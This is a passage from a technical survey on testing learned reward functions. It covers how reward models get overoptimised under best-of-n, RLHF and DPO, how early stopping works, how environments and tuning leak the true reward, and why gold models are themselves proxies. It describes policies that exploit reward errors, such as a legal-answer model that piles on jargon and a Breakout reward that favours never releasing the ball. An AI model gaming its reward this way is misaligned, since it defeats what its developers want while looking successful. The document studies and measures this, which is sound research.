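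The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from small divergences to larger ones, although they chose it after seeing all the curves. Neither formula fitted the inferred scores satisfactorily.

Gao and colleagues think $\alpha$ reflects the effect of selection on noise, and they expect distribution shift to account for most of $\beta$. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since no experiment varied one cause while holding the other fixed.

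### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline and raised the peak. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the models grew. The peak is sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from $d = 10.3$ to $d = 20.1$ and raises the gain there from 3.1 to 5.0.

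More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. The effect of data on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ was too irregular to describe with a formula.

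A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the gap between inferred and gold scores was almost identical. The larger policy therefore didn't exploit the reward model faster, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score and to pass its peak. Part of this divergence is unrelated to the reward, since a policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither reward model's score. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore large for best-of-n but may be very small for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the inferred score instead, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

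Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't change a policy's gold score at a given divergence. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. It did raise the inferred score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

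Later results fit the early-stopping account. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the inferred reward but improved the policy's win rate, as expected if the weaker penalty had let training run past the peak. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped greatly when the policy trained on an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary when the reward model had been made pessimistic. A reward model that doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers gives the policy less reason to go too far, so there is less for the penalty to prevent.

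Replacing the reward model partway is a more promising way to change the curve itself. Suppose training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model at each stage. If every stage follows the same formula from its own starting point, each contributes $(d/k)\big(\alpha - \beta\ln(d/k)\big)$, and the total is

$$d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10.3$, three stages would raise the gain from 3.1 to 6.5. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it, and they note that it must fail once the stages become very short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes simulations of repeated rounds with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from one round to the next, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, so real gains from extra stages may end sooner than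 the logarithmic formula predicts.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The irregular effect of data left open how much further a policy can be optimised if a developer collects ten times as many comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) addressed this question. It is the source of the limit given earlier on the expected gain, $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$, where $K$ is the divergence budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a prompt.

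The proof handles the two quantities separately. For the budget, it uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of that quantity's average exponential under the old policy. Applied to $t$ times the reward gain, with normally distributed rewards, this becomes

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

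The best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the data, the same calculation applies to the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant answers among those compared, with $\ln(1+2pM)$ replacing $K$.

With $p = 0.01$, the smallest and largest datasets in their experiments give the following limits. The last column shows the number of answers at which best-of-n uses up the budget the data can support.

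| Comparisons $M$ | $\ln(1+2pM)$ | Limit on the gain | Matching $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.56 nats | $2.26\sigma$ | 34 |
| 300,000 | 8.70 nats | $4.17\sigma$ | 16,300 |

Five hundred times as much data doesn't quite double the limit. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. If the $M$ comparisons cover every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, they determine a full ranking of those answers, and a policy that uses the ranking comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit when both data and budget are large.

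Aouad and colleagues updated Gao and colleagues' design with newer and larger models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models that learned from it had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that people had written for a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained reward models on subsets of these comparisons of different sizes and evaluated each model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

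For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$, then fitted several formulas for how this peak grew with $M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter models, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The results were similar for larger reward models and when label noise reversed a third of the choices.

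These fits rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. They are weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over plain $\ln M$. The two larger reward models fitted $\sqrt{\ln M}$ better, but its advantage was not statistically significant with the smallest models, and plain $\ln M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The larger datasets contained more prompts rather than more comparisons per prompt, and 600 comparisons came from just two prompts. The experiments therefore measure the value of covering new prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on the same few prompts might help much less.

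The theory implies that the divergence budget, which sets the length of training, should grow in line with $\ln(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons raise the budget by about 2.3 nats. In best-of-n sampling, this allows about ten times as many answers, because divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. A developer who optimises less than this wastes information in the comparisons, while optimising more brings no further gain and exposes the policy to harm from the reward model's errors.

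The rule needs some calibration before it can be used to decide when to stop. Nobody knows $p$ for a real collection of prompts. The limit is also a ceiling on what any policy could gain from the data, so the curve for a particular reward model may turn down well before reaching it. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights a fixed pool of answers, and didn't train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that training a policy uses far more divergence for the same gain, so a budget of 8.7 nats would probably stop a training run much too soon.

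The slow growth may carry over. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, the divergence increased roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If that held here, 500 times as much data would justify only about 1.8 times as many steps.

### The same decline without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. The policy itself then defines an implicit reward for an answer $y$,

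$$\hat{R}(y) = b \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}$$

where a smaller constant $b$ lets the policy move further. One might hope that such a policy can't overoptimise, since it only ever fits a fixed dataset.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $b$ for each. As a stand-in for the true reward, they measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Policies allowed to diverge further often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and then got worse.

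Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The win rates therefore rise and then fall as $d$ increases, but the fits don't show which formula describes this better. The largest model trained with IPO, however, showed little or no decline.

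The explanation is similar to the one for a frozen reward. The comparisons leave much of the behaviour undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has seen the third. DPO's training penalty depends only on how likely the policy is to give the first answer relative to the second. A policy that splits its choices evenly between those two is therefore optimal, and so is one that always gives the third answer.

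These experiments show that researchers still need to measure the true score throughout optimisation, even when they don't use a separate reward model. They don't test whether a reward can train a second policy, because the reward and the policy are the same object.

### Curves that don't rise and then fall

An imperfect reward does not always make the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with an inferred reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong everywhere, but it ranks answers correctly, so increasing $n$ never lowers the true score.

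*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the true reward curve under methods such as best-of-n: it keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. The paper states a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward. This is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of inferred reward, 1 for answers above the 99.999th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of the selected answer is then 0.10 for $n = 1$, 0.91 for $n = 100$, 0.10 for $n = 10{,}000$ and 1.00 for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the curve has two turning points. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n when the true reward, as a function of the inferred score, rises to one peak and then falls. That may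 be common, but an experimenter has to check it.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a different kind of reward. A cheap language model graded answers against a checklist of criteria, and a policy trained on the resulting score. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had dropped more than 21 points from its peak by step 600. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the judge would shift the curve up or down but couldn't make it bend. Removing a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the drop on science questions to 16.4 points, with little effect on the height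 of the peak.

The true score can also fall from the beginning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Over the first three checkpoints, the reward used for training rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33%. The recorded divergence at the third checkpoint was only 0.007 nats. If that figure is an average per token, as training software often records it, the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger. Even so, limiting divergence would not have led to a good stopping point after the first checkpoint, because there was none. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 percentage points.

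With robots, the true score improved on average. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a policy propose up to 75 short sequences of arm movements at a time and used a simulator with deliberately introduced errors to pick one. Over all 60 tasks, the share of attempts completed safely rose from 43.8% with one proposal to 47.0% with 75. A simulator without errors would have raised it to 49.8%, so the faulty one achieved about half of the possible gain. On some tasks, though, more proposals made the results much worse. In one that involved handing over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such tasks because they showed the effect, and each percentage for a single task comes from ten attempts, so the pooled figures are the better guide to what usually happens.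 However, a rising average can hide tasks on which the true score is already falling.

Changing the reward can also remove the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a second network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a penalty based on this error from the reward before choosing the best answer. In these experiments, the score under standard best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the score under the penalised version kept improving.

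### Stopping without the true reward

The peak in the true score is easy to find when $R$ is available. Real applications lack $R$, and the inferred reward doesn't show where the peak is because it keeps rising after the true score starts to fall. A developer without any true scores has to decide in advance how much to optimise.

A developer can choose when to stop optimising by first doing a trial run with a gold model. The developer uses the gold model to label as many synthetic comparisons as there are human ones, trains a reward model of the intended size on them, optimises a policy against it with the intended method, and notes the divergence at which the gold score peaks. The developer then stops the real run at or before that divergence. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the trial might work with a smaller policy, but not with a different optimisation method. It is still uncertain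 whether the stopping point will transfer to the real run, because people's judgements may contain errors that the gold model's labels lack.

Given that uncertainty, it is safer to stop too early than too late. The fitted formulas show how much a misjudged distance costs:

| Distance $d$ at which training stops | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
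| Half the peak distance | 75% | 85% |
| The peak distance | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the peak distance | 0% | 61% |

Since $d$ is the square root of the divergence, half the distance means a quarter of the divergence. A developer who stops at half the estimated peak distance still gets most of the benefit if the estimate is right, and reaches the peak if the estimate was double the true value. Stopping early doesn't help if the true score falls from the start, so a few early answers are worth checking by hand.

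A few true scores allow a better choice of $n$. The best-of-n formula has two unknowns, so two measurements determine it. If people judge the gain to be 0.70 at $d = 1$ and 0.825 at $d = 1.5$, then $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and the peak is at $n = 43$. An error of 0.025 in the second judgement would shift the estimate to 29 or 72, but either choice would lose less than 1% of the gain because the curve is so flat near its peak.

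HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, doesn't assume this formula. It takes a sample of answers with both inferred and true scores, and uses the density $nu^{n-1}$ to calculate how the average true score would change with $n$. It then solves for the $n$ where the slope is zero. The sample only has to be collected once, so the true scores could come from a judge that is too expensive to use throughout. In their tests with a gold model, HedgeTune found the peak where there was one. With some reward models, any amount of selection lowered the true score, so the best choice was to leave the starting policy unchanged.

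The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to pay for a better judge occasionally. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word as the one used for training, which made it too expensive as a training reward but not as a check every 20 steps. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best score should then score it again on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

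An experimenter testing a reward fixes the amount of optimisation in advance, so early stopping of this kind is part of using a reward rather than testing it. Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find the peaks they fitted, so those peaks show how high the gold score could get when training on a reward model if someone already knew when to stop.

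## What the score can hide or misattribute

The training algorithm, the environment and the experimenter's choices also affect the new policy's score on the true reward, and any of them can make the inferred reward look better or worse than it is. The true reward may also be a poor measure of what people want.

### Splitting the gap in two

Let $\pi^*_{\hat{R}}$ be a policy that is exactly optimal for the inferred reward. Adding and subtracting its true return splits the reoptimisation gap:

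$$G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_{\hat{R}}) = \underbrace{\big[G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi^*_{\hat{R}})\big]}_{\text{reward term}} + \underbrace{\big[G_R(\pi^*_{\hat{R}}) - G_R(\pi_{\hat{R}})\big]}_{\text{optimiser term}}$$

The reward term is the loss from optimising $\hat{R}$ perfectly. The optimiser term is the relearner's loss or gain from optimising it imperfectly. The three-by-three gridworld shows how differently the two terms can combine. The bad entry in the table is the 0.2 for pressing down in the bottom-right corner.

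| Inferred reward | What the relearner does | Reward term | Optimiser term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad entry | Presses down in the corner forever | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| One bad entry | Misses the corner, walks straight to the goal | 0.729 | −0.729 | 0 |
| Identical to $R$ | Never finds the goal | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

A faulty inferred reward and a perfect one can produce the same gap in true reward. With a weak optimiser, the faulty reward can even get a perfect score, because the new policy never learns to exploit the fault.

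The split is this clean only when $\pi_R$ is itself optimal. In Gleave and colleagues' maze with the moved wall, the gap of −1.55 means that the policies trained on $R$ fell at least 1.55 short of the best possible return. Such a shortfall makes the reward term too small. If $\hat{R}$ has several optimal policies with different true returns, the experimenter also has to say which one the split uses.

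Outside small environments nobody can compute $\pi^*_{\hat{R}}$, but comparing the *inferred* returns of the two trained policies is an easy partial check. If $\pi_R$ has a higher inferred return than the relearner, the optimiser has failed, because it missed a policy that does better on the inferred reward. The reward may be wrong as well. If the relearner has the higher inferred return but the lower true return, the reward is wrong, because it ranks a worse policy above a better one. The frozen-reward runs in Atari, where the predicted reward rose as the game score plummeted, look like this second case.

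The check misses the error in the middle row of the table, where both policies walk to the goal, and catching it takes a stronger optimiser. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' network size, training time, action resolution and observation noise. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so a good score with one optimiser is weak evidence that a slightly stronger one would also score well. These rewards were deliberately misspecified, not inferred from feedback, but the argument doesn't depend on where the error came from.

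An inferred reward for Breakout, the Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, appears to have passed the test for this reason. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) used comparisons of 12 mediocre demonstrations to sample many plausible rewards, then trained a policy on their average. The policy scored 392.5, while the best demonstration scored 32. They also calculated the predicted returns of other policies, averaged over the sampled rewards. One of these policies never releases the ball.

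| Policy in Breakout | Steps per episode | Predicted return | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained briefly on the true reward | 214 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Trained longer on the true reward | 1,071 | 21.5 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the averaged inferred reward | 3,250 | 88.1 | 392.5 |
| Never releases the ball | 99,994 | 6,256.2 | 0 |

Doing nothing has 71 times the predicted return of the trained policy. Longer episodes explain only part of this, because the predicted reward per step is also higher, at 0.063 against 0.027. Training either didn't find this exploit or had no way to reach it. An optimiser that found it would have produced a policy that scored 0 on the true reward, instead of the impressive result.

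Experimenters can look for such errors without further training by computing the inferred return of trivial policies, such as doing nothing, acting at random, or repeating one action. If one of these has a higher inferred return than the relearner, the inferred reward has an error that the relearner did not exploit. Brown and Niekum used disagreement between the sampled rewards as a warning sign. The 5th percentile of predicted return was −134.9 for the policy that does nothing and 25.2 for the trained policy.

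Researchers sometimes weaken the optimiser on purpose. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) analyses why planning over a shorter horizon than the true one often gives better results. A short horizon restricts the policies that the learner can produce, so it overfits less when demonstrations are few. This is a legitimate technique, but the resulting score measures the reward and the horizon together, so it doesn't show how well the reward would work with a longer horizon.

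### Correct rewards that fail

Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when $\hat{R}$ matches what the user wants but the training algorithm fails to optimise it. Unhelpful shaping is one cause. In the earlier gridworld example, the helpful shaping set the potential $\Phi$ to minus the number of moves still needed. If an inferred reward contains the opposite shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to that number, the four moves to the goal earn −1.3, −1.2, −1.1 and 0, for a discounted return of −3.27. Pushing against the wall in the starting cell earns only −0.4 a step, but −4 in total if the agent does it forever.

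Walking to the goal is still optimal, as the theory of shaping guarantees. But the first three moves all look worse than pushing against the wall, so an algorithm that gives too little weight to later rewards will learn to push. If training cuts episodes off after ten steps, pushing loses only 2.61 and actually becomes the better choice.

The scale of the inferred reward can also affect the score. Multiplying a reward by 0.01 doesn't change which policy is optimal, but many algorithms add a bonus for random behaviour to keep the agent exploring, and the bonus doesn't shrink with the reward. In a single choice between actions worth 1 and 0, with a bonus of 0.1 per nat of entropy, the best policy under the combined objective picks the better action 99.995% of the time. When the rewards are multiplied by 0.01, it does so only 52.5% of the time.

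A correct reward may also be too sparse for the new policy to find. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation, includes a path with ten two-way choices where any wrong turn leads to a dead end. An agent choosing at random reaches the rewarded end once in 1,024 attempts, and with twenty choices it would do so about once in a million.

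In larger environments, it can be hard to tell how much of a gap is a false failure. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted rewards for two Atari games directly to the true reward values, which should be easier than learning from comparisons or demonstrations. They fitted the rewards with the game score visible on screen, then trained policies with and without the score visible.

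| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

In Seaquest, removing the display lowered the score of the policy trained on the *true* reward by 812, even though that reward doesn't depend on the display. This drop must come from policy training, and it is almost as large as the gap of 1,034 between the policies trained on the true and learned rewards with the display visible. The learned reward may well have caused that gap, but these scores alone aren't enough to show it.

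Before comparing inferred returns, it helps to divide the inferred and true rewards by their standard deviations on the same transitions, so that an exploration bonus affects them equally. The comparison will then expose many false failures. If a second algorithm or a longer run succeeds with the same frozen reward, the first optimiser caused the failure.

### Wrong rewards that pass

Retraining shows which behaviour an optimiser learns from the reward, but not how the reward ranks the alternatives. In the earlier example, the user's ranking A, B, C and the reward's ranking A, C, B both send the agent to A, so the gap is zero until A becomes unreachable. Freire and colleagues built a test around this situation. The demonstrator starts at the root of a small tree and always goes to the best leaf, while the learner starts on a branch that leads only to two other leaves. The demonstrations don't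 show which of those two is better, although comparisons could.

Two rewards that lead to the same behavior in a predictable environment can lead to different behavior in a random one. Gleave and colleagues describe a gridworld in which the direct route runs beside a cell that is either harmless or a cliff with a penalty of 4. If the agent always moves in the chosen direction, it takes the direct route under both rewards. If it sometimes slips, the optimal policy for the cliff reward takes a longer route with a penalty of 1. A test without slipping therefore can't show whether the inferred reward includes the cliff penalty.

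In some environments, the score can't distinguish between any rewards. Gleave and colleagues mention one that moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, so every policy has the same return. A control policy trained on a constant reward can detect this problem. If the control does as well as the policy trained on $R$, the score in that environment doesn't test the inferred reward.

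Michaud and colleagues found a wrong reward that passed this test even when they changed the environment. In their gridworld, a goal block appeared at random in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered it. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, suggested that the learned reward hardly used the image from before the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had become a much cruder rule that outputs 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

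They tested the guess with images they had edited by hand. When they deleted the goal block, the learned reward was wrongly close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal block, the learned reward was wrongly close to 0 when the agent reached one of the two.

Michaud and colleagues then trained policies in an environment that always had two goal blocks. The learned reward gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. That small difference was enough for the policies to do almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues say the learned reward would fail if the environment also contained an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The agent would head for the object and earn a true return of 0.

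A transfer test detects only the errors that its particular change exposes. Edited inputs can test a specific suspicion without training a policy. They can also raise false alarms, as they did here by exposing errors that did no harm in the two-goal environment.

Someone who will deploy the policy they have just scored only needs the inferred reward to produce the right behaviour where that policy will be used. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that in practice people often want the expert's policy rather than its reward. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider recovering the reward unnecessary if the aim is only to imitate. But a good score is not enough for someone who will train on the reward again. For example, the reward behind the Breakout policy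 that scored 392.5 could train the next agent to do nothing, even though that policy plays well.

### When the end of an episode gives the task away

In many standard environments, an episode ends as soon as the agent fails or succeeds. The agent can learn the task from this even if the reward contains no information about it. In the gridworld, a reward of −0.1 for every transition doesn't depend on where the goal is. But reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the penalties, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route. Its true return is 0.729 and its reoptimisation gap is 0. With +0.1 for every transition, the agent avoids the goal forever and its true return is 0.

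Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls over. GAIL's usual reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert. They fixed $D$ at 0.5, so every step gave a reward of 0.69. A policy trained on this constant reward, without any demonstrations, scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's return and higher than the score from direct imitation of the expert.

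If GAIL's sampler matches the expert, its classifier also ends up at 0.5 everywhere, so the reward is the same for every input and therefore useless. In Hopper, a relearner trained on this reward would still score far above a random policy.

Jena and colleagues distinguish *survival bias*, which comes from rewards that are always positive, from *termination bias*, which comes from rewards that are always negative. They show that survival bias can occur even with a perfect classifier that pays 1 for each expert action and 0 for anything else. One step from the goal, finishing earns 1. Stepping back and forth instead earns

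$$0 + \gamma + 0 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

which exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.618. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it comes to 4.74, so the agent prefers to dither in front of the goal.

An always-negative reward encourages the agent to end the episode quickly. In the simpler of Jena and colleagues' gridworlds, where only reaching the goal ended the episode, the agent learned the task from a constant negative reward, without any demonstrations. In others, touching lava or opening the wrong door also ended the episode. There, GAIL with an always-negative reward settled on poor policies even though it was trained on demonstrations, because failing quickly also stops the penalties.

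The bias can vary between implementations of the same algorithm. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL on two three-state tasks in which the agent can either end the episode or continue. Two matched the expert when it was best to continue but did worse than random when it was best to stop. The third succeeded when it was best to stop and failed when it was best to continue. A benchmark with only one of these tasks would have ranked the implementations by a bias unrelated to learning from demonstrations.

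Kostrikov and colleagues address this by adding an artificial state after the end of an episode and learning a reward for it, instead of implicitly giving it 0. The classifier can then learn whether the expert's episodes end. This let a simulated robot arm learn from 600 human demonstrations, which it had completely failed to do before. Jena and colleagues object that the artificial state is the same after success and failure, and in their tests the method did poorly when episodes could end in several ways. They propose the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. They argue that it removes both biases, but they assume a perfect classifier. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, this reward is mostly negative and encourages the agent to end the episode.

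Correcting the bias doesn't remove the clue. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, Kostrikov and colleagues' fix only lets all algorithms exploit the clue equally. The documentation warns that in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole, and MountainCar, where it drives up a hill, a learner needs to know only whether the reward is positive or negative.

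As a remedy, the documentation recommends running every episode for a fixed number of steps. If Hopper falls over, it lies there until time runs out, and a constant reward gives every policy the same return. A relearner can then do well only if $\hat{R}$ distinguishes hopping from lying down. Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes for this reason, and by default the library won't run GAIL, AIRL or its preference-learning method without them.

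Real tasks end when a robot falls, which is an argument for letting a learner use that fact. The documentation allows this where the ending is a trivial part of a complex task, such as a robot solving a Rubik's cube without falling over, as long as the experimenter discloses it. The argument is much weaker in Hopper, because staying upright is a large part of the task.

An environment can give clues other than endings. In Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues found that the learned reward responded most consistently to the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help, and the learned reward depended mainly on the ball's position.

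### Choosing by the true score

Experimenters can also leak the true reward by using true returns to choose settings, checkpoints or runs. Part of the resulting improvement is luck. If 20 settings are equally good, with an average true return of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 between runs, and each is run once, the best run will score about 89. Repeating the chosen setting with new random seeds exposes the luck, because its score falls back towards 70.

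New seeds don't help if the choice used real information about $R$. In the earlier best-of-n example, reward A did much better with 43 answers than with 10,000. An experimenter who picks $n$ by looking at the true score will report the peak score, and the result will replicate. But someone who has only the inferred reward wouldn't know which $n$ to pick.

When episodes can end early, even the choice of the learned reward's sign can matter a great deal. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that a GAIL user has to know something about the true reward to choose between an always-positive and an always-negative form. An experimenter who tries both and keeps the one with the better true return has used the true reward to choose the sign, and in CartPole the right sign is enough to solve the task.

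Less obvious choices can also leak the true reward into the result. An earlier method had squashed the inferred reward into a fixed range before policy training, but Brown and Niekum used the raw values because their method performed better that way. If they judged this by scores in the same five games they report, the choice leaked a little of the true reward. One such choice is unlikely to explain a rise from 32 to 392.5 in Breakout, but several could determine which of two closely matched methods scores higher.

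Tuning is safest with quantities that don't involve $R$, such as accuracy on held-out comparisons. Xu and colleagues select the planning horizon with a form of cross-validation. Tuning the relearner by its inferred return is also fair, and makes the test stricter by strengthening the optimiser. If tuning must use true returns, the experimenter can tune on some tasks and report results on others.

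A placebo run detects information about $R$ leaking from either the environment or the experimenter. The experimenter randomly shuffles the labels on the comparisons, fits a reward to them, and uses the same tuning, training and selection as for the real reward. Shuffled labels contain no information about $R$, so if the resulting policy scores well above a random policy, the information is coming from somewhere else.

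### How true is the true reward?

When a program labels the clips, it often samples its choices from the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner then fits. Such a test can't show what happens if people's choices don't follow that formula.

The same problem arises when a reward is learned from demonstrations. One of Freire and colleagues' tasks offers a safe two-step route to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the same reward or to a penalty of 100, for an average of −49.5. The simplest maximum-entropy methods assume that the demonstrator can reliably follow any high-reward trajectory, as if the demonstrator could choose the shortcut's outcome. A reward learned on this assumption may favour the shortcut. The assumption is true in deterministic environments, so testing there hides the mistake.

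Christiano and colleagues compared synthetic with human feedback. On simulated robots, human comparisons ranged from about half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On the four-legged Ant, human feedback did better, apparently because the annotators had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse. But on Q*bert, the agent never learned to finish the first level from human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. Synthetic feedback is a reasonable stand-in on average, but on a particular task it can overstate or understate how well human feedback would work.

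With human feedback, a gap may also mean that the annotators wanted something other than $R$. The annotators who favoured hitting the ball in Pong over scoring points produced a reward that does badly by the game score but may have matched their choices well. A useful control is to show people recordings of the relearner and of the policy trained on $R$, without saying which is which. If they consistently prefer the relearner, the error is in $R$, the supposed true reward.

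Hand-written rewards are often wrong in this way. Karwowski and colleagues argue that it is often better to treat a reward function as a proxy for the real objective than as the objective itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) groups hand-crafted objectives with rewards inferred from human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, AI labels and automatic checkers as the sources of proxies for language models. A gold reward model trained on human annotations is also a proxy.

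A gold model is most misleading when it shares errors with the reward model under test, for example because both overrate long answers. Suppose an answer's gold score is $V + S$ and its inferred score is $V + S + X$, where $V$ is what people really want, $S$ is the shared error and $X$ is the reward model's own error, all independent and standard normal. If we pick the answer with the highest inferred score out of 100, that score averages 4.34, with equal contributions from $V$, $S$ and $X$. The gold score rises by 2.90 on average, but the real gain is only 1.45. Sampling more answers won't expose the problem, because the gold score always counts $S$ as true reward. A second gold model, trained on different data from a different starting model, may give different scores, and a small sample of human judgements can show which model is closer to what people want.

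Comparing learning methods only requires a hidden function that the learner has to recover from limited feedback, whether or not that function is what anybody wants. The Atari game score works even if nobody cares about the points. But such a comparison doesn't show that a method captures human wishes, because the experiment contains neither the human errors nor the unstated preferences that make those wishes hard to learn.

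## What retraining costs, and measures that compare rewards without it

Every score from retraining takes a full training run, and one score means little because both reward fits and relearners vary by chance. The total cost in environment steps is a product:

$$\text{steps} = \text{reward fits} \times \text{seeds per fit} \times \text{environments} \times \text{reward checkpoints} \times \text{steps per run}$$

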